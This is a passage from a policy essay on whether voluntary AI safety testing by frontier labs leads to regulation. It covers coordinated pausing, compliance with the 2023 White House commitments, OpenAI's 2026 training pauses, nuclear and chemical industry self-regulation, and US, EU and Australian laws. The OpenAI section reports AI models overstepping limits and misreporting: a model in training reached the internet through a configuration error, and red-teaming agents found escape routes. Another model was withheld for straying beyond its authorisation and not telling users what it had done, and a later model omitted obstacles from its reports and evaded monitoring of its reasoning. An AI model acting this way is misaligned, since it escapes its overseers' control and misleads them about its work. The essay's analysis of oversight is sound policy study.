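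These are a critic's accounts, and a coding model may need a different test from a chatbot. But each time, the company settled the question in its own favour after the model was ready. The xAI case is the closest to the two-company example, because there was a published test with a numerical threshold and the model's result was well over it. A shared standard could close some of these gaps by stating in advance which models each test covers and who decides in a doubtful case.

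### Coordinated pausing

An escape clause lets every company go ahead once one has. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed the opposite rule in 2023, under which every company stops once one of them finds danger. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outsiders test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and similar models.
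3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer and any outside investigators work out what went wrong and add protections.
5. Work resumes when the models meet a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the threshold that triggered the pause.

The pause would also cover publishing related research, and companies would restrict access to similar models already on sale. They can't restrict access to a model that anyone can download, so participants would have to stop releasing frontier models openly.

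If both companies in the earlier example joined such a scheme and kept to it, A could hold back without fearing that B would release and leave it with −2. What makes them keep to it differs between the four versions that Alaga and Schuett describe:

| Version | Who decides when work resumes | What makes companies comply |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer | Public pressure and whistleblowers |
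| Pausing agreement | The developers together | Penalties in a contract |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor that tests everyone's models | Contracts with the auditor |
| Required pausing | A regulator | Fines and other legal powers |

Voluntary pausing is close to Karnofsky's soft pressure. Alaga and Schuett consider it the easiest version to achieve but would prefer any of the others. They find the mutual auditor particularly promising, because every company would face the same tests and thresholds, and the auditor could partly monitor whether companies had paused.

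They doubt that developers would sign a binding agreement, perhaps because it would make each company pause much more often. If each of six companies has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing a test in a given year, a company acting alone would expect to pause once every ten years. Under the agreement, all six would have to pause if any one of them failed, and the chance of that is 47 per cent a year. Many of those pauses might result from false alarms at a competitor. A company that had fallen behind might even welcome a failure, because the pause would give it time to catch up.

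A company could also sign the agreement and then break it. If the contract sets a fine of 0.5 in the example's units, a company that gains 1 by releasing still comes out 0.5 ahead after paying, so it will release unless the damage to its reputation outweighs that gain. Companies also have no agreed definition of a "similar" model, and they would need to comply with competition law. In a survey that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93 per cent of 51 experts agreed that developers should pause after finding sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The experts supported pausing in principle, but they were not being asked to sign a contract.

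### Compliance with the White House commitments of 2023

In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models internally and externally, share information about risks, and protect the files of unreleased models. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses how well all sixteen companies kept their commitments.

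They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For each company, they looked for evidence in documents the company had published by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if the documents showed it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise.

The sixteen companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent (four indicators). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with at least 60 per cent. On protecting model files, the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero.

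A company with a low score may still have kept its promise. The companies promised to publish what they did only in the commitment on public reporting, and they have good reason not to describe their security in detail. Apple had less than six months between signing and the cut-off date. Some companies that scored zero on protecting model files mostly do not develop their own models.

High scores are also hard to interpret. OpenAI had outsiders test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, months before it made the commitments, so it earned some of its points for things it already did. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell how much the commitments changed the companies' behaviour. No indicator measures whether a company held back a model that failed a test. The study is therefore good evidence that outsiders could not check many of the promises, but weak evidence about what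 companies do when keeping a promise becomes expensive.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI has held back work at some cost to itself on at least three occasions:

| Decision | How long it lasted | What came immediately before |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing some training in the summer | Two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity |
| Pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models in September | 11 days | A model in training reached the internet |
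| Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra in September | About seven weeks, until GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it | Concerns among its researchers about the model's behaviour |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* names the attack and the early evidence about Astra as the two developments that underscored the growing risks. The attack and the Astra capability test therefore both contributed to the summer pause, though the attack probably mattered more than the test or the staff letter of July. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models, which requires about 20 per cent more computing power according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The monitoring still needs this extra computing power after a pause ends.

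No dangerousness test prompted the September pause. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

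During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents attack its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws, cut its training systems off from the internet and, by its own decision, resumed training on 1 October. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems during a review earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had since patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

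OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room that can stop any research task within 35 seconds, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. This could make caution less disruptive, because a company that can quickly stop one task may not need to halt all its training.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest to what the proposal describes, because OpenAI held back a finished model that had not yet harmed anyone. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the model had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

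A behaviour test may have helped stop the release of GPT-6.1. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task goes beyond its permitted target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. If GPT-6.1 did worse on this test, then an incident led to a test that stopped a release. But the press reports give no score or threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether the model failed a test or worried researchers made a judgement.

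OpenAI was also under strong outside pressure. It confirmed the decision only after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported it, and a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The company may have made the same choice without that pressure, but this case is not evidence that it would have.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it held back the predecessor, GPT-6.1, because it was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what work it had done. The safety document for GPT-6.2 reports mixed results on the second point. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, notes that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most behaviour tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. It was also better at evading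 the monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. GPT-6.2 may still have been an improvement on GPT-6.1, but without a published threshold, nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it met the standard that GPT-6.1 had missed.

All three decisions were fairly easy for a company of OpenAI's size. It could sell its existing models throughout, and in November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now requires safety cases, which are reasoned arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough, and that its new requirements slow its releases. A delay of six months or a year would be a much harder test of whether the practice holds.

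That trial may come soon. In late November, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described debates about keeping future models inside the companies or halting training of more advanced ones, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Anthropic said it had delayed one stage of training to strengthen security, but neither company announced a general halt.

OpenAI has proposed shared limits on how capable models may become before developers show that their safeguards work. It argues that a company holding back alone can lose ground to its competitors, as in the two-company example, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The proposal resembles coordinated pausing, except that developers would stop at an agreed level of capability instead of waiting for one model to fail. OpenAI has not set the exact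 threshold.

### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Two older industries tried to regulate themselves after disasters. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation worldwide. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a programme that required member companies to follow codes on matters including pollution and accident prevention.

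Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that American factories reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and some of the evidence suggested that they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to join. King and Lenox argued that because the programme had no outside inspections or real penalties at the time, a company could share in the programme's good reputation without reducing its emissions.

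In 2013, however, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that taking part reduced accidents at members' plants by roughly two-thirds, but they found in a separate study that it did not reduce pollution. One possible reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people. If AI companies behave similarly, voluntary rules will work better against failures that hurt the company and its customers than against people misusing its models to harm others.

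American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Teams that include staff from other operators regularly inspect and grade each plant. INPO does not publish the grades, but the operators' chief executives see them, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums. Plants had far fewer unplanned shutdowns in the following decades, but government regulation also became stricter in that period, so the decline can't be attributed to INPO alone.

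INPO also needed the regulator's help. The political scientist Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that its management was to blame, and the company's top executives soon left.

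| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's accident hurts the others | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All the important companies belong | No | Yes | No |
| Outsiders regularly inspect members | No | Yes | At a few companies |
| Insurance depends on the results | No | Yes | Rarely |
| A regulator can stop a company that fails | Not for breaking the codes | Yes | Not in the United States |

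AI companies share the first condition with the nuclear and chemical industries, but it was not enough for the chemical makers. Embedded evaluators make inspection at Anthropic more like INPO's, though INPO's inspectors come from an organisation that every nuclear operator belongs to and none can dismiss.

Nuclear operators also had less to lose by helping one another than AI companies do. In the 1980s most sold electricity in their own regions, where they had no competitors, so sharing a safety lesson did not lose them customers. Federal law gave them another reason to watch each other. If an accident does more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, every operator has to contribute, and its share can exceed $100 million for each reactor it runs. AI companies compete for the same customers, and none has to pay for damage done by another's model.

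## Whether voluntary tests lead to law

A regulator backed INPO, and Karnofsky hoped that one would eventually back AI testing too. In his 2022 sketch, governments turn the companies' principles into regulation once the voluntary practice has spread. Supporters think that working tests give lawmakers something proven to adopt. Critics think that voluntary tests make a law seem less urgent and let companies define their own duties.

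### The two arguments

In the supporters' argument, safety experts at different companies settle on the same practices, and a standards organisation writes them down precisely. Legislators then refer to the standard in a law, which binds companies that never volunteered. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung describe roughly this path as common in the United States, where privately written standards are one of the main sources of compulsory safety measures. A standard spares legislators from making technical judgements, and a standards organisation can revise it faster than a legislature can amend a law. One drawback O'Keefe and colleagues list is that industry employees are heavily represented in the organisations that write standards.

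Voluntary tests could delay or weaken legislation, as critics argue. Legislators may think the voluntary practice is good enough and put off passing a law. Or they may pass a law that only requires companies to follow their own policies, which gives companies a reason to promise less in them.

Both sides could be partly right, because voluntary tests could make a law less likely to pass but more effective if it does. Suppose that without voluntary tests, a legislature has a 40 per cent chance of passing a law that would prevent 30 per cent of the harm. With good tests to copy, the law would prevent 80 per cent, but the chance of passing it falls to 25 per cent. The expected reduction in harm still rises from 12 to 20 per cent. If the chance fell below 15 per cent, the expected reduction would be smaller than without voluntary tests, leaving aside any harm the tests prevent directly.

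The first American attempt succeeded only briefly. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented a second round of pledges as steps to take while the government worked on regulation. Weeks later, an executive order required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sketched how this reporting could develop into a power to refuse a release. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which he could do without Congress because it was not a statute.

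### What the laws require

The laws that followed took more from the companies' safety policies than from their tests:

| Law or plan | Testing | Published policy | Independent check | Who sets the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The company assesses risk by its own methods | Yes | None required | The company |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | Yes | None required | The company |
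| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Required, but the company chooses most tests | A summary, where needed | Outside evaluation, with exceptions | The company, subject to the regulator's review |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | Yes, from 2028 | Yearly audit from 2028 | The company |
| Australia's plan of November 2026 | Independent evaluation of models | Yes | Independent evaluation, details undecided | Undecided |

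California requires large developers to write, publish and carry out a safety framework. An earlier version of the bill behind that law would also have required audits, starting in 2030 so that the young auditing industry had time to grow, according to the California State Assembly committee paper. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates sought audits in New York too, but that neither state's final law includes them.

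Illinois took many of its law's core duties from the other two states but added a yearly audit. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), an independent third party will audit each large developer's compliance. But if two companies set different thresholds, one could release a model as dangerous as one its competitor held back, and an auditor could find that both had followed their policies.

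The European Union's AI Act goes further and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. Developers can follow the voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Companies that sign it define their own levels of acceptable risk, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to test models itself, fine developers and order a model off the market. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but the Act still applies to it. Companies may also influence how the code develops. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* reported that signatories had been invited to join a task force on the code's implementation.

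Australia's plan could give companies less control. On 10 November 2026 the government announced six duties for frontier AI companies, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Companies would have to secure their systems, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, publish safety frameworks, and respond to updated standards. A new regulator would enforce them. The government has not yet published a draft law, defined "frontier company" or "serious risk", or set the penalties.

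The same day, the government released recommendations from a review of how an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a government health website. The announcement came after that incident, but several of the duties resemble what companies already do voluntarily.

### When a policy becomes legally binding

Anthropic's response to SB 53 is the critics' best example. Anthropic endorsed the bill, but shortly before the law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, because it defines levels of risk without attaching binding protections to them. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy rather than the document with legal force, so an auditor who checked compliance with the framework would probably find nothing wrong.

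One defence of the two documents is that a company may make more ambitious promises if it does not risk a penalty for each one it breaks. That would help preserve the voluntary policy, but it also means the law does not enforce the more ambitious promises. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, has argued that SB 53's lack of detail is a strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to write good technical standards. Gallagher agrees that legislators should not write them, but does not want companies to do it either. She points to American accounting, in which an independent body supervised by a federal regulator writes the rules.

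The penalties are also small. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, while the company in the previous section's example gained $1 billion by releasing a model that had failed its test. A $1 million fine could still help if it drew the attention of employees and investors to a broken promise.

### Whom the size limits leave out

The American laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and reserve most duties for companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, uses the same limit on training compute but different financial limits, as Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains. Four invented companies show who would have to do what:

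| Company | California and Illinois | FRONTIER Act as introduced | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 5 × 10^24 calculations, no revenue | Nothing | Nothing | Basic documentation |
| B: 2 × 10^26 calculations, no revenue, $2 billion spent on AI in three years | Reports on releases and incidents | Reports on releases and incidents | Full duties if it offers the model in the EU |
| C: as B, but with $200 million in revenue | Reports on releases and incidents | Published policy and yearly audit | Full duties if it offers the model in the EU |
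| D: 10^27 calculations, $20 billion in revenue, $30 billion spent on AI in three years | Published policy, and a yearly audit in Illinois | Published policy, yearly audit and a licensed verifier | Full duties if it offers the model in the EU |

In the United States, only a norm could lead company A to test its model for danger or company B to publish its thresholds. Safe Superintelligence plans to sell nothing until it has built a superintelligence, so it could spend billions of dollars and remain in B's position. Companies A and B have no revenue and still need to raise money, which at least makes them more susceptible to informal pressure than D.

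Belfield defends limits based on compute because they spare small developers and because only a few giant companies can afford frontier training. But he acknowledges that his case would weaken if better methods reduced the compute needed for training. More of the dangerous models would then come from companies like A, which none of the American laws covers.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord contains four commitments:

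1. Monitor models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not break into other systems.
2. Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls.
4. Appoint an independent board committee to oversee the work and receive the reports.

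The accord sets no threshold and does not say when a company must hold back a model. It also names no common auditor or test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes.

Nobody can enforce the accord in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves. That wording supports the idea that voluntary practice can lead to law, but it includes no date or commitment to support a bill.

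The signatories have since promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. In October, Anthropic gave METR's evaluators access similar to an employee's. This fits the third commitment, but Anthropic had pledged such access before the accord. It is therefore too early to say whether the accord has changed what any signatory does.

### Verification bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act would give people outside the companies more control over safety policies than any state law does. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. A new Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for safety policies, and large developers would need a yearly compliance audit. The largest developers would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier to judge whether their protections were good enough.

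The bill would require company policies to incorporate widely accepted industry practices, so voluntary tests could become legal requirements if they became widely accepted. For example, if companies agreed on a test for biological weapons risk, a regulator could expect every large developer to use it.

"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which could be a permissive standard. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so a verifier who compared only expected values would approve it.

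A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, initially for up to 45 days. Defying such an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. At that rate, the penalties for a single violation would take 100 days to equal the $1 billion gain in the earlier example, but deliberate defiance would also be a crime.

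The House has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would add audits and disclosures on AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Trump can still veto their bills.

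Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes rival plans from other lawmakers. Senator Mark Warner wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to lead a process for testing and verifying models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development until a new safety agency exists.

None of the three speakers at a December panel predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, said lawmakers first had to decide what an AI audit would measure and against which standards. Agreed voluntary tests could help them decide.

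### Attempts to override state law

A federal law could also weaken existing rules by replacing state AI laws with looser ones, though none has done so far. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and restricted some broadband funding for states whose laws his administration considered onerous.

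The administration has also influenced bills before they became law. In February 2026 it told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have barred states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. Trahan's November outline would let stricter state laws stand, so a state could still require a specific test or set a threshold. She has not released the full text.

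### Which argument the record favours

The evidence supports the critics' claims about what laws require more than their claims about whether legislatures act. Three states passed laws after the leading companies had published safety policies, so voluntary practice did not prevent legislation there. Congress has passed no comparable law in the three years since the first White House pledges, but disputes over state law and the administration's opposition to regulation could also explain this. The administration was already challenging state laws before the companies signed the accord, so the accord cannot have caused that opposition.

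All three states let each company set its own threshold, and none requires a particular test. Supporters can reply that the companies had no common set of tests to offer. They can also cite the move from published policies in California to audits in Illinois as a sign that the rules are becoming stricter.

Whether voluntary tests continue to lead to law depends on provisions that are new or not yet in effect. Illinois's first audits are more than a year away, Australia has not published its bill, and the European Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months. If the Illinois audits find that companies are following weak policies, legislators would have evidence for setting thresholds themselves, but they may instead conclude from the companies' compliance that no further law is needed.
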